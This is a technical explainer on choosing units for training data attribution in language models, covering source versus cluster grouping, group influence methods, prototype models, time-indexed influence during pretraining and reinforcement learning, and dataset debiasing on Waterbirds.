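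A source can easily outscore a random set of documents, because documents from one site resemble one another and their scores tend to rise or fall together. A fairer comparison combines whole small sites, chosen at random, until they match the source's size. The number of sources also matters, because if an engineer checks 10,000 sites that are no different from random text, about 100 will land in the top 1% by chance.

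## Grouping by source labels or by learned clusters

Host names and dataset names come with the data, so an engineer who uses them has few boundaries to choose. With learned clusters, the engineer chooses the embedding model, the number of clusters, and which clusters to discard or merge. Each choice can create a partition artifact. But clusters can make better units, because one website or dataset often mixes very different kinds of text.

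### How engineers build clusters

Most methods turn each document into an embedding and group the embeddings with the k-means algorithm. K-means starts with k centres, often picked at random. It assigns every document to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its documents, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing.

Diao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLIMB*, followed this recipe on two large collections of mostly web text. The team, based mainly at the chip maker NVIDIA, worked in four steps:

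1. **Embed.** The team computed an embedding for every document.
2. **Cluster.** K-means divided the documents into 1,000 clusters. The team wanted many clusters at this stage so that each would be narrow.
3. **Prune.** Small classifiers rated text from 1 to 5 on qualities such as educational value and advertising. The team dropped the clusters that failed a fairly loose threshold, which left 240.
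4. **Merge.** The team joined clusters whose centres lay close together, which left 16. (Its main experiments used 21, and the corpus it released has 20.)

Pruning removes 760 of the 1,000 clusters, so the remaining 240 don't cover the whole collection. To explain a model trained on all of it, an engineer has to keep the discarded text as a separate unit of attribution.

### Coherence, names and owners

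A document's recorded source can be a poor guide to its content. Peng, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Topic Models are Data Mixers for Pre-training Language Models* (later retitled *Topic Over Source*), clustered SlimPajama, a corpus of 591 million documents from seven sources, by topic. Stack Exchange and GitHub documents were mostly about technology, but the two general web collections were spread across most topics. An attribution score for either web collection is therefore an average over science, entertainment and many other topics.

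Learned clusters are at first more coherent than groups based on source labels, but merging them undoes some of the benefit. Peng and colleagues reduced 10,000 clusters to 300 and then to 12. One of the original clusters contained salsa recipes and another contained antique jewellery businesses, and both ended up in a topic called "Lifestyle".

Learned clusters are also harder to label than websites. A website has a name that everyone can check, while a cluster has only a number until someone describes it. Peng and colleagues had GPT-4o, a language model, summarize each of the 10,000 clusters from ten documents, although the average cluster held about 59,000. When they later asked GPT-4o to choose the best of the 12 topics for individual documents, its first choice matched the cluster's topic 57% of the time, and its top three included that topic 81% of the time. Some of the mismatched documents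 fit several topics, but another labeller would probably still file a fair amount of the text ranked under "Health" elsewhere.

A cluster also has no outside owner, so it suits decisions the developer makes alone, such as how often to train the model on a given kind of text.

### Why two clusterings can disagree

K-means can produce different clusters from different starting points. Suppose an embedding gives each page two numbers. The first is 0 for law and 2 for medicine, and the second is 0 for news and 1 for tutorials. The corpus has equally many pages of each of the four kinds. The summed influence scores for each kind, where positive means helpful, are as follows.

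| | Law | Medicine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | −3 | −2 | −5 |
| Tutorials | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 4 |

With two clusters, k-means can stop at a division by subject or by format, because in both cases every page is already closest to the centre of its own cluster. The two subject clusters look equally helpful, whereas one format cluster is very helpful and the other is harmful.

Engineers usually run k-means several times and keep the run with the tightest clusters. Here, that run would always divide the examples by subject, because subjects lie further apart than formats in this embedding. The result would be stable, but it would hide the important difference between formats.

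Real embeddings have a similar bias: their clusters match topic more closely than format. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, wrote two sets of 24 categories for web pages, one for topic (such as "Science & Technology") and one for format (such as "Tutorials"). They refined the definitions by checking how a large language model applied them, then trained small classifiers to label a corpus of 200 billion tokens. They also divided the corpus into 24 clusters with k-means and compared the groupings using normalized mutual information, which is 0 if knowing a page's group in one division reveals nothing about its group in the other, and 1 if it determines that group. The clusters scored 0.46 against topics and 0.13 against formats. With 576 clusters, the scores changed by at most 0.03, so finer clustering didn't match the formats much better.

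Format can matter a great deal. Wettig and colleagues estimated which training mixture would most improve a small model on each of two tests. The best mixture for HellaSwag, a test of common sense, had far more tutorials, while the best for MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, had more academic writing and question-and-answer forums. An engineer who ranked only k-means clusters could easily miss both effects.

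### Topics against sources in training experiments

Most of the evidence on whether topics or sources make better units comes from data mixing, where developers decide how much of each group a model should see. In their survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) note that the groups are often just the data sources, and they name finer divisions as a direction for future work. The choice of groups also affects training directly. One of the standard rules they describe gives every group the same weight, so splitting a source in two doubles its weight relative to each of the other sources.

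Peng and colleagues compared reweighting SlimPajama by its seven sources with reweighting it by their own 12 topics. They trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 30 billion tokens and averaged accuracy over nine tests. Average accuracy was 43.5% without reweighting. A simple rule that shifts weight towards small groups gave 43.8% with sources and 44.7% with topics. RegMix, which trains many tiny models on different mixtures and fits a formula to predict the best one, gave 43.9% with sources and 44.4% with topics.

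Grouping by topic did better than grouping by source both times, but by less than a point. There were 12 topics and only seven sources, and more groups give a method more to adjust, so some of the gain may come from the number of groups rather than how they were defined. The best average, 45.2%, came from raising the share of science, relationships and health by hand. Those three topics also had the largest gains on the same nine tests in the team's other experiment, so that figure may be slightly inflated.

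Wettig and colleagues kept the number of groups at 24, so their comparison is fairer, though it doesn't include grouping by source. For each way of dividing the data, they trained 512 small models to choose a mixture, then tested that mixture on a one-billion-parameter model.

| Division used for reweighting | Average accuracy on nine tests |
|---|---|
| None | 51.6% |
| K-means clusters | 53.2% |
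| Formats | 53.4% |
| Topics | 53.7% |
| Topics and formats together | 54.6% |

The three single divisions are within half a point of each other, and Wettig and colleagues warn that their mixture predictions are sensitive to noise. Combining topics and formats helps more than switching between single divisions. Wettig and colleagues had rejected host names as too fine a grouping because the corpus had more than 14 million of them.

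Wettig and colleagues also tested how much of a quality filter's benefit comes from the mix of topics and formats it selects. Quality filters rate each document and keep the best, so a filter that prefers academic text also changes the share of each topic and format. The experiment copied only those shares and picked documents at random within each group. This recovered 84% of the average gain over unfiltered data for the FineWeb-Edu filter and 35% for DCLM-fasttext. Topic or format is therefore a reasonable unit for explaining what the FineWeb-Edu filter did, but most of the DCLM filter's benefit came from choosing particular documents within each group. The same experiment could test any proposed unit by keeping the group proportions, picking documents at random within each group, and measuring how much of the effect remains.

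### Scoring websites without any training

There are too many host names to evaluate with hundreds of training runs, but they can be ranked without new training runs. As Wettig and colleagues describe it, Thrush and colleagues (2025) divided a web corpus into almost 10,000 groups based on frequent host names. For each host, they measured the perplexity of 90 existing open language models, meaning how badly each model predicts the host's text, and then how closely those perplexities tracked the models' benchmark scores. A host ranks high if the models that predict its text well also score well on the benchmarks.

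The method can cover thousands of websites because it only runs existing models, but it doesn't measure the effect of removing a site from the training data. A site can rank high even if none of the 90 models trained on it, perhaps because strong models predict all careful writing well. The ranking may help a developer decide what to add to the next training run, but a publisher can't use it to determine how much its site contributed to a particular model.

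### Which embedding to cluster

A second embedding model would produce different clusters from the same text. Sam, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Similarity Metrics for Data Selection for Language Model Pretraining*, compared five kinds of embedding on the Pile, a corpus that people assembled from many chosen sources. They measured how well the clusters matched those sources:

$$\text{purity} = \text{average over clusters of } \frac{\text{examples from the cluster's commonest source}}{\text{all examples in the cluster}}$$

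They also measured whether a language model partway through training had similar losses on examples in the same cluster:

$$\text{variance reduction} = \frac{\text{variance of the loss over all examples}}{\text{average variance of the loss within a cluster}}$$

Random clusters have a variance reduction of 1, and higher is better. Scores on either measure can be compared only between clusters of equal size, since a cluster with one example always has a purity of 1.

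Gecko, an embedding model built for search, came third on purity but did poorly on variance reduction. Its clusters followed the sources well and didn't group examples of similar difficulty. Embeddings from a smaller, 200-million-parameter version of the language model being trained led on both measures.

In a third comparison, Sam and colleagues used each embedding to choose a varied fifth of the Pile and trained a model on it. Gecko came second, with an average score of 53.3, compared with 53.8 for the small language model's embeddings and 51.9 for a random fifth. The ranking of embeddings therefore depends on the task, and none of the three tasks is attribution. Two texts can be equally hard for a model even if it learns unrelated things from them. One pair of examples from the same cluster was about two people in government from different countries and centuries.

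### Generalized Group Data Attribution

For attribution, the useful similarity is in what examples do to the model, and gradients measure that more directly than embeddings of the text. Ley and colleagues tested this in their framework for scoring whole groups. They compared four ways of forming groups:

- at random;
- by k-means on the raw features, such as pixels;
- by k-means on the trained model's internal representations;
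- by k-means on gradients, taken with respect to the activations just before the model's final layer.

Group sizes were powers of two from 1, which is ordinary attribution, to 1,024. The data were credit applications, MNIST, CIFAR-10 and QNLI, whose task is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

Grouping saves compute because it requires one gradient per group instead of one per example. The gradient of a sum of losses is the sum of the gradients, so a single pass gives a group's total gradient as long as the group fits into one batch. Beyond that size, the speed-up levels off. For TracIn and the standard influence function, a group's score is exactly the sum of its members' scores, so on large groups it has the same errors as adding up the individual scores.

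TRAK and the Fisher variant of influence functions estimate the Hessian from the gradients of individual examples. Ley and colleagues also substitute group gradients in this estimate, which works if the gradients within each group point the same way. If two examples in a group have gradients of 1 and −1, the sum of their squares is 2, but the square of their sum is 0, so the group contributes nothing to the estimate.

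To test the groupings, Ley and colleagues removed the highest-scoring groups until a fifth of the training data was gone, retrained, and measured how far accuracy fell. Gradient clusters generally did best, and on MNIST they came close to single-example scores in a small fraction of the running time. Random groups did worse. In the top random groups of 64, about half the examples had positive individual scores and half had negative ones, so the scores largely cancelled when added together. The top gradient cluster of 64 contained only examples with positive scores, under all three scoring methods.

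Grouping made attribution 10 to 50 times faster in many settings. TracIn took 311 seconds on MNIST for single examples and under 7 seconds for groups of 1,024. On CIFAR-10, one version of influence functions sped up less, from 827 seconds to 443, probably because grouping doesn't shorten its inverse-Hessian step. Forming the gradient clusters also takes some computation, since the model has to process every example once.

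The effect of group size is clearest in the search for wrong labels. Ley and colleagues flipped some training labels, then checked the data starting with the lowest-scoring groups. They measured the area under the curve of errors found against data checked, which is about 0.5 for a random order.

| Data and method | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, TracIn | 0.637 | 0.646 | 0.650 | 0.642 | 0.529 |
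| CIFAR-10, TracIn | 0.700 | 0.702 | 0.704 | 0.705 | 0.707 |
| QNLI, influence (Fisher) | 0.667 | 0.695 | 0.684 | 0.605 | 0.508 |
| Credit, influence (Fisher) | 0.604 | 0.582 | 0.552 | 0.495 | 0.510 |

On MNIST, groups of 16 scored slightly better than single examples and took 18 seconds instead of 208, but with groups of 256 the search was little better than chance. On CIFAR-10, groups of 256 did not lower the scores. On the credit data, every increase in group size up to 64 lowered them. Evidently, a group size that works on one dataset may not work on another, and even the good scores here are modest.

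The differences look much larger in the pruning results. Ley and colleagues removed the quarter, half or three-quarters of the data with the lowest scores and retrained. When they used TracIn scores and removed three-quarters of the data, MNIST accuracy was 96.1% if they removed groups of 1,024 and 85.8% if they removed single examples. The corresponding accuracies were 87.5% and 74.4% on CIFAR-10, and 83.3% and 46.4% on QNLI.

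The tables compare group pruning only with single-example pruning, not with random pruning, so they show only that pruning by group scores is safer than pruning by single-example scores. Single-example pruning is a weak baseline, since its 46.4% accuracy on a task with two possible answers is worse than guessing. With 1,024 images per group, MNIST divides into only about 59 groups. If each group contains a mixture of easy and hard images, removing 44 groups may be fairly close to removing images at random, and random removal might do just as well. To show that they identify dispensable data, the group scores would need to beat both random removal of images and random removal of whole clusters.

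### PRISM, a model with clusters built in

All of these methods group the data and then explain a finished model, whereas *PRISM* (Ley and Adebayo, 2025) builds the groups into the model during training. PRISM is a family of language models from the start-up Guide Labs, with 130 million to 1.6 billion parameters. Each model learns a set of prototypes, points in its internal space that each stand for a recurring pattern in the training data. The largest has 16,384 prototypes.

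When the model is about to predict a word, it has a list of numbers, z, that summarises the text so far. PRISM compares z with every prototype, keeps the few most similar ones, and rebuilds as much of z as it can from them. The remainder, r, is whatever they don't account for. The scores for all possible next words are then

$$\ell = W r + \sum_{i} \alpha_i\, W p_i,$$

where W is the model's output layer, p_i is a prototype and α_i is its similarity to z, which is never negative. The sum runs only over the few prototypes kept. An extra term in the training loss pulls each prototype towards some real piece of training text, and another pulls each piece of text towards some prototype. A further term keeps r small.

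The formula is a sum, so each term shows how much one prototype contributed to the predicted word. Ley and Adebayo link each prototype to its nearest training text in advance. Attribution then takes no more computing than predicting the word.

The split into prototypes is exact, but prototypes are matched to training text only by similarity. Ley and Adebayo report no experiment in which they remove a prototype's text and retrain. They also note that the search for the nearest text stops improving after scanning about 1% of the training data. This suggests that many other passages would match each prototype about as well, so removing the displayed ones would probably change nothing. The groups also don't partition the corpus, because each contains only the passages closest to its prototype and the rest of the corpus is unassigned.

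Much of what the prototypes capture has little to do with content. Ley and Adebayo count about 35% that deal with the forms of words and 20% with grammar, while roughly 7% cover medicine and biology. To find out which medical text a model used for an answer, a reader would first have to set aside the prototypes for word forms and grammar.

Ley and Adebayo report that PRISM's quality is within 5% of an ordinary model of the same size. The 1.6-billion-parameter PRISM has a validation loss of 2.84, compared with 2.72 for its ordinary counterpart and 2.78 for an ordinary model with half as many parameters. PRISM therefore raises the loss by more than halving an ordinary model's parameters does, although it does slightly better than the half-size model on benchmark questions.

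### Choosing the number of clusters

The silhouette score is a common guide for choosing the number of clusters. For one document, let a be its average distance to the others in its cluster and b its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. The score is (b − a) divided by the larger of the two, so a value near 1 means the clusters are well separated. Peng and colleagues used it to choose among four numbers of clusters and picked the smallest, 10,000, so an even smaller number might have scored higher.

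The silhouette score also depends on which differences the embedding represents most strongly. In the law and medicine example, the division by subject scores 0.76 and the division by format scores 0.38, although only the division by format separates helpful pages from harmful ones.

Benchmark accuracy doesn't determine the right number of clusters either. Diao and colleagues tried between 48 and 2,000 initial clusters, and between 15 and 30 after merging. The average score of their one-billion-parameter model stayed between 59.9% and 60.6%, compared with 57.9% for a random mixture. Many clusterings therefore work well enough for choosing a mixture, but the text that gets the credit may differ between them.

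For attribution, the amount of retraining an engineer can do limits the number of clusters in practice. With 16 clusters, the engineer can remove each in turn and retrain a proxy model with several seeds, but this is not feasible with 10,000. The engineer can start with the largest feasible number and score a sample of individual documents from each leading cluster. If about half the scores are positive and half negative, as in the random groups of 64, the cluster is too mixed to act on and needs splitting. When the aim is to find errors, the engineer can plant some wrong labels and try several cluster sizes to see where detection collapses.

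### Testing a conclusion with a second clustering

Suppose removing a cluster of 10,000 home-repair pages raises the loss on a set of practical questions by 0.12. To check whether this result depends on the clustering, an engineer can repeat the experiment with a new random seed, then a different embedding model, then a different number of clusters. Changing only the seed is a weak test, because an embedding that groups pages mainly by subject will still do so with a new seed.

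Cluster numbers don't carry over from one run to the next, so clusters have to be matched by the documents they contain. If 8,500 of the 10,000 pages reappear together in a new cluster of 9,000, the two clusters share 8,500 of the 10,500 pages that appear in either, an overlap of 81%. The engineer can then remove only the shared pages and, in a separate test, a random set with the same number of tokens. If removing the shared pages still raises the loss by about 0.12 and removing the random set doesn't, the finding no longer depends on the exact boundaries of either cluster.

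The pages may instead scatter over a dozen clusters in the second embedding. The retraining run still measured a real effect from removing all 10,000, but "home repair" may be the wrong description. Perhaps the pages mattered because they were step-by-step instructions, and the second embedding grouped them with recipes and software guides. The engineer can check by labelling every page in the corpus that gives instructions, using a classifier like those Wettig and colleagues trained, then removing instructions about home repair and instructions about everything else in separate runs. If both removals hurt the model about equally per token removed, the engineer should attribute the effect to instructions, of which the original cluster was only the part that the first embedding grouped together.

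## Adding training time to the unit

A cluster of home-repair pages usually gets one score for a whole training run, although the model may learn from those pages early on and gain nothing from them later. Suppose a model trains on a children's page about animals twice, and we measure how the page changes its loss on a question about penguins. The first time, the page lowers the loss by 0.03 because the model is still learning that a penguin is an animal. The second time, it raises the loss by 0.02 because it groups penguins with cats and dogs while the model is learning what sets birds apart. A single score for the run would combine these effects into a net reduction of 0.01.

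That total is a fair guide for deciding whether to delete the page, but it would be misleading for planning the order of training. If dropping one showing doesn't change the effect of the other, showing the page only early would contribute 3, and showing it only late would contribute −2. A time-indexed unit separates the two effects by pairing an example or group with the step or stage at which the model trained on it.

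### Scoring one example at one step

TracIn computes one term for each saved checkpoint and sums the terms, so an engineer who keeps the individual terms has a score for each of those points in training without extra computation.

Each term measures only the immediate effect, though, and later training can make that effect irrelevant, for example if it includes many copies of the same page.

Another approach is to omit the example from one step, keep every later batch (the set of examples used in one update) the same, and compare the finished models. Hara and colleagues defined this difference in 2019. Suppose a model is a single number, and each update moves it a tenth of the way towards a training value. If one update that would have moved the number by 0.5 is omitted, the two runs initially differ by 0.5. Every later update pulls both runs towards the same value, so the gap shrinks by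 10% each time. It is 0.17 after ten more updates and less than 0.003 after fifty. The same omission therefore changes the finished model much more if it happens near the end of training.

For a model with many parameters, the estimate for an example z that the model saw at step s, in a run of K steps, is

$$\mathrm{effect}(z, s) \approx \eta_s\, \nabla T(\theta_K)^{\top} \left[ \prod_{t=s+1}^{K-1} (I - \eta_t H_t) \right] \nabla L(z, \theta_s).$$

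Here η_t is the step size and H_t is the Hessian of the loss on the batch at step t. The last term is the change the example made to the parameters. Each factor in the brackets shrinks that change in the directions that a later batch constrains and leaves it unchanged in the others. Multiplying the result by the gradient of the target gives the change in the target.

*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) made this practical for language models. The method computes everything except the target's gradient in advance and stores the result as the example's data value embedding. The score for any new question is then the dot product of that embedding and the question's gradient. The calculation starts at the last training step and works backwards. An example's embedding begins as its own gradient times the step size, and every later example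 with a similar gradient reduces it. An early page about quantum computing therefore loses most of its score if many similar pages follow. Identical copies can get different scores when different text comes before and after them, whereas the influence function always scores them equally.

To check the scores, Wang and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits, then retrained it with one image at a time left out, either from the last pass through the data or from every pass. The embeddings' scores correlated strongly with the real effects in both cases, while influence-function scores correlated very weakly.

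### Early, middle and late data

Wang and colleagues then scored the training data of a 410-million-parameter model from the open Pythia family of language models, which they trained on 1% of the Pile. After they adjusted for step size, the average score was briefly very high at the start, low for a long stretch, and then rose steadily to the end. They attribute the early peak to large gradients that affect the rest of training, and the low scores in the middle to smaller gradients and the many similar examples still to come.

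A document's score therefore depends partly on when it happened to appear in training. In another run, GPT-2 was trained on a collection of Wikipedia articles for three passes, and the test text was an exact copy of a training passage about a military video game. After the first pass, a passage about war history scored highest, while the matching passage had fallen in the low-scoring stretch of training. After the second and third passes, the matching passage scored highest. These timing effects mostly average out for a website with 1,000 pages spread at random through training, but not for a website with one page.

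The estimates are weakest for early data. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared this kind of score with real retraining and found that the error grows with the step size and with the number of updates that follow the omitted one. They found a larger problem in the formula above, which assumes plain gradient descent. Most developers train with AdamW, which rescales each parameter's update using running averages of past gradients. When they used a corresponding formula for AdamW, the rank correlation with retraining on GPT-2 rose from 0.37–0.48 to 0.73–0.84, depending on the step size. For a one-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on instructions, it rose from 0.16 to 0.28 at the largest step size and from 0.33 to 0.67 at the smallest.

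The early peak that Wang and colleagues report therefore comes from the part of training where their method is least reliable. A second experiment gives the peak some independent support. They trained the same kind of model on batches chosen so that their gradients matched those of a validation sample. Choosing batches this way only in the first stretch, less than 4% of the run, gave about half the benefit of doing so throughout. Doing so in the late stretch as well gave nearly all the benefit.

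### Influence that changes sign

The penguin example is plausible. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) predicted such reversals in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* and then looked for them. (This is a different team from the one that proposed the faithful group Shapley value.) The prediction came from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics according to which a neural network can learn in stages, switching abruptly from one kind of solution to another.

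They measure influence at a single checkpoint by sampling many parameter settings close to it. If the loss on a training example and the loss on a test question tend to rise and fall together across these settings, the example helps with the question. If one tends to rise when the other falls, it hurts. During a switch between two solutions, some of the settings follow the old solution and some the new one. The covariance between the two losses is then

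$$\mathrm{Cov} = \text{average covariance within each solution} + p(1-p)\,(a_i - b_i)(a_j - b_j),$$

where p is the share of settings that follow the old solution, a_i and a_j are the average losses on the example and the question under the old solution, and b_i and b_j are those under the new one. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the settings divide evenly and only 0.09 when they divide nine to one, so influence can peak in the middle of a switch. If the new solution is better for the question but worse for the example, the second term is negative, and an example that was helping can start to hurt.

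Lee and colleagues tested this on a network that learns the features of eight living things. It learns to separate animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. The data on dogs helped the network learn about sparrows while it was learning to separate animals from plants, but hurt once it was separating mammals from birds. The influence peaked each time the network began to make a new distinction.

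They also omitted the dog for 100 passes at a time, starting at different points in training. The omission hurt learning about cats most at around pass 3,000 and helped most at around pass 6,000, which matched the measured influence. For sparrows, the critical period came earlier. They recorded the loss only during the omission, so the test shows when an example matters to learning but not whether a gap of 100 passes changes the finished model.

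The clearest evidence from a language model concerns induction, the ability to continue a sequence that has appeared earlier in the same text. Lee and colleagues trained a small model several times for 15,000 steps, with the same starting parameters and data order. In each run, they quadrupled the weight of the tokens that follow such a pattern during a different 500-step window. Without extra weight, the parts of the model that perform induction formed at around step 7,000. Extra weight in the earliest windows delayed or prevented this, and extra weight at steps 2,000 to 2,500 made little difference. At steps 4,000 to 4,500 or 5,000 to 5,500, it made induction appear sooner, as early as step 5,000. The same extra weight on the same tokens had opposite effects at different times. The exact windows might differ with other starting parameters, since the experiment used only one set.

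Lee and colleagues warn that totalling an example's influence over the whole run, as TracIn does, can hide that the example was essential at one stage.

### Measuring progress without a test question

All of these scores depend on a target, and the choice of target can be awkward early in training, when a model fails most tests. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, use the finished model itself as the reference point. A batch's contribution at step t is the amount by which its update reduces the squared distance to the final parameters θ*:

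$$\mathrm{Cont}(B_t) = \lVert \theta^* - \theta_t \rVert^2 - \lVert \theta^* - \theta_{t+1} \rVert^2.$$

If a model has a single parameter that is now at 4 and will finish training at 10, an update to 5 reduces the squared distance from the final value from 36 to 25, so it contributes 11. An update to 3 increases the squared distance from 36 to 49, so it contributes −13. Nishida and colleagues divide each batch's contribution among its examples and estimate the results from saved checkpoints.

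The method was applied to 18 Pythia training runs with 154 checkpoints each. For every interval between checkpoints with enough data, the analysis took 100 training sequences from each of 26 subject areas and examined the top and bottom 5% by contribution. In the first half of training, texts about science and computers made up a large share of the bottom group. Later, their share of the bottom group fell and their share of the top group tended to rise, while books and literature became more common at the bottom. This shift appeared in models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, though it came later in smaller models. It also appeared in runs with different starting parameters and data order, except for one whose loss was already known to be erratic.

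When Nishida and colleagues scored the same sequences with TracIn against held-out text from four subject areas, they didn't consistently find the crossover, and the results depended on the target. Early in training, the sequences that helped most with science text were mostly about science, while science and technology sequences were common among the lowest scorers for text about books or hobbies. The crossover therefore describes movement towards the parameters where these runs happened to finish. It doesn't establish that literature teaches a model more at first, or what would improve a particular ability.

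The early half of the finding is also less certain. On the smallest model, the correlation between Nishida and colleagues' estimates and the exact contributions was 0.62 at around step 1,000 and 0.95 at around step 100,000. Rankings barely changed when they moved the endpoint from the final step, 143,000, to step 140,000, but changed markedly with much earlier endpoints.

### When the model writes its own training data

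In online reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training text. It writes several answers to a prompt, called rollouts, a reward function scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Because the model changes with every update, the natural unit is a rollout at the step when the model wrote it. Removing a rollout also changes the later training data, because a slightly different model would write different answers. The formula for omitting one example assumes that later batches stay the same, so it describes this case poorly.

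*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested whether gradient scores can find the rollouts that taught a model a new behaviour. The test system, BehaviorTrace, planted a behaviour with a known cause in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Ten examples taught the model to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". The model then trained for 1,000 steps with GRPO, a method that compares the rewards of several rollouts for the same prompt. During the first 200 steps, a random half of the rollouts could earn a large bonus for containing "QZXBT". In an earlier version of the experiment, where the bonus lasted the whole run, retraining without the rewarded rollouts cut the rate of the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of random rollouts had no effect.

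The time index located the right period of training but didn't identify which rollouts in it mattered. Among the top-ranked rollouts, 38% to 42% had earned the bonus, compared with about 9% by chance, but ranking by gradient size alone, without reference to the behaviour, did equally well. GRPO learns nothing from a group of rollouts with equal rewards, and the bonus made rewards unequal, so large gradients marked the steps where the bonus applied. The scores also used one gradient for all the rollouts in a step, so they couldn't separate those rollouts. Within the steps where learning took place, every method was within about three points of chance.

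Nautiyal then computed a separate gradient for each rollout. The behaviour was so common by then that rollouts without it were unusual text for the model, and a simple measure of each rollout's probability under the model distinguished the two kinds at least as well as any gradient method. After adjusting for this, the gradient's direction ranked a rollout with the behaviour above one without it 49%, 62% and 63% of the time in three training runs, where 50% is guessing. Generating new rollouts from the second run's model lowered its figure from 62% to 53%. A single run or batch of rollouts can therefore be misleading.

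A smaller unit looked more promising. In all three runs, the gradient of the "QZXBT" tokens alone pointed in a similar direction to a target that Nautiyal built from the same tokens in real answers. A rollout's full gradient mixes those few tokens with everything else in the answer. But the test used only one artificial word, which a plain text search would also find, so the result is little evidence about behaviours such as flattery that spread through a whole answer.

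### Using attribution to steer pretraining

If the value of data changes during training, a developer could use attribution to adjust the data while the run continues. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* argues for this and defines the quantity the developer needs as how much a particular change of data would change some measure of ability, given the current checkpoint, the current mixture and the remaining training budget. The mixture and the remaining budget are new conditions on the time-indexed unit. An extra million pages of chemistry may be worth less if the mixture already contains plenty, or if too few steps remain to learn from them.

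In the proposed loop, developers track abilities across checkpoints, trace a change to its likely sources, and form a hypothesis about what those sources have in common. They then test a change to the data in a short trial, checking that safety and other abilities don't suffer. If the trial succeeds, they turn the shared property into a rule for choosing new data. They seek a rule because a ranking of documents is useful only for the run that produced it, whereas a property such as "explains each step" could guide later runs without new attribution.

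The paper contains no new experiments, but it specifies that its argument would be refuted if rules from attribution failed to beat simpler filters on new text with the same total compute. That total includes the compute used to discover the rules, and the simpler filters can use their matching share for extra training or tuning. Wang and colleagues' batch selection shows that acting on gradients during training can help one run, but it doesn't show whether the lessons carry over to the next.

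Deng and colleagues' results suggest how far ahead such a system should look. They scored candidate data by its estimated effect a set number of training steps later. Looking a short or moderate number of steps ahead often selected data as well as looking to the end of training, or better, because errors in the estimate build up over more steps. The best look-ahead was longer when step sizes were smaller.

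### When to record the time

The time index is worth keeping when a developer controls the order of training. For example, a curriculum may put most of the mathematics in the last third of the run. A high score for mathematics could then reflect its content or its late position, and the developer can distinguish the two only by training a small model with the same text placed earlier.

When training has several stages, a sentence that appears in both pretraining and fine-tuning counts as two units, and the second has far fewer updates after it to dilute its effect. A ranking that mixes fine-tuning examples with pretraining pages therefore partly reflects when the model saw them, so comparisons are safer within a stage, including in searches for harmful fine-tuning data.

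Deleting an example removes it from every training pass, so a decision about deletion doesn't need a separate estimate for each time the model saw it. Wang and colleagues estimate the total effect of the omission by adding up the example's embeddings from all passes.

Developers have to plan for time-indexed scores before training starts, because they can't recover most of the records afterwards.

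| What to keep | What it makes possible | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Order of batches, step sizes and optimizer settings | Matching each example to its step | Small |
| Checkpoints | TracIn terms, stagewise scores and distance to the final parameters | 3.7 TB for 154 copies of a 12-billion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter |
| Compressed gradients for each example | Data value embeddings | 171 GB for 1% of the Pile with a 410-million-parameter model |
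| Text of every rollout | Scoring the answers that actually trained the model | Depends on the number and length of answers |

At the rate in the table, compressed gradients for one pass over the whole Pile would take up about 17 terabytes. Much of the computation can run in parallel, because Wang and colleagues' method can work backwards from several checkpoints at once and combine the results.

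Checkpoints should be closest together early on, when the parameters change fastest. Pythia's public checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart after the first 1,000 steps, which was too coarse for Lee and colleagues to see in detail how induction forms. So they trained their own copy of the smallest model and saved it every 100 steps for the first 20,000.

For reinforcement learning, the log should contain the rollouts themselves. Nautiyal's logs held only short codes computed from the text, so the scores for individual rollouts came from new answers that the model generated at a saved checkpoint, not from the answers it had trained on.

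## Finding the training groups behind a model's failures

A developer often starts from a finished model that fails on one kind of input and wants to know which training data to change. How the developer groups the test cases defines the failure, and therefore the attribution target, while how they group the training data sets the attribution unit.

### Spurious correlation and the worst group

Waterbirds is a standard set of photographs for studying this problem. The task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds, and the training photographs mostly show landbirds on land and waterbirds on water. A model can do well by looking at the background, and then fail on a duck in a wood. This link between background and bird is a spurious correlation, because it holds in the training data but has nothing to do with what makes a bird a waterbird.

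Bird type and background together give four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group that the model handles worst:

$$\mathrm{WGA} = \min_{g} \Pr[\text{the model is right} \mid \text{the test case is in group } g].$$

In *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024) trained an ordinary model on Waterbirds. Its accuracy averaged 83.4% over the four groups but was 57.9% on the worst group, which has 56 training images. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) separated the birds from their backgrounds and tracked how a model responded to each during training. Its response to the background settled much earlier than its response to the bird.

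A photograph of a landbird in a forest has the right label and gives the model accurate information about the bird. The failure comes from how many such photographs there are, so a useful method has to identify a set of examples rather than a single one.

### How D3M chooses what to remove

D3M needs a small validation set in which every case has a group label, but it doesn't need group labels for the training data. It works in four steps:

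1. **Score every pair.** TRAK estimates how each training example changes the model's confidence in the right answer on each validation case. A positive score means the example helps. Jain and colleagues averaged the scores over 100 models, each trained on half of the data.
2. **Average by group.** For training example i and validation group g, τ(g)_i is the example's average score over the cases in g.
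3. **Weight the groups.** Groups with a high loss, ℓ_g, count for more. The result is the example's alignment score:

$$A_i = \frac{\sum_g e^{\ell_g}\,\tau(g)_i}{\sum_g e^{\ell_g}}.$$

4. **Remove and retrain.** Drop every example with a score below zero and train a new model on the rest.

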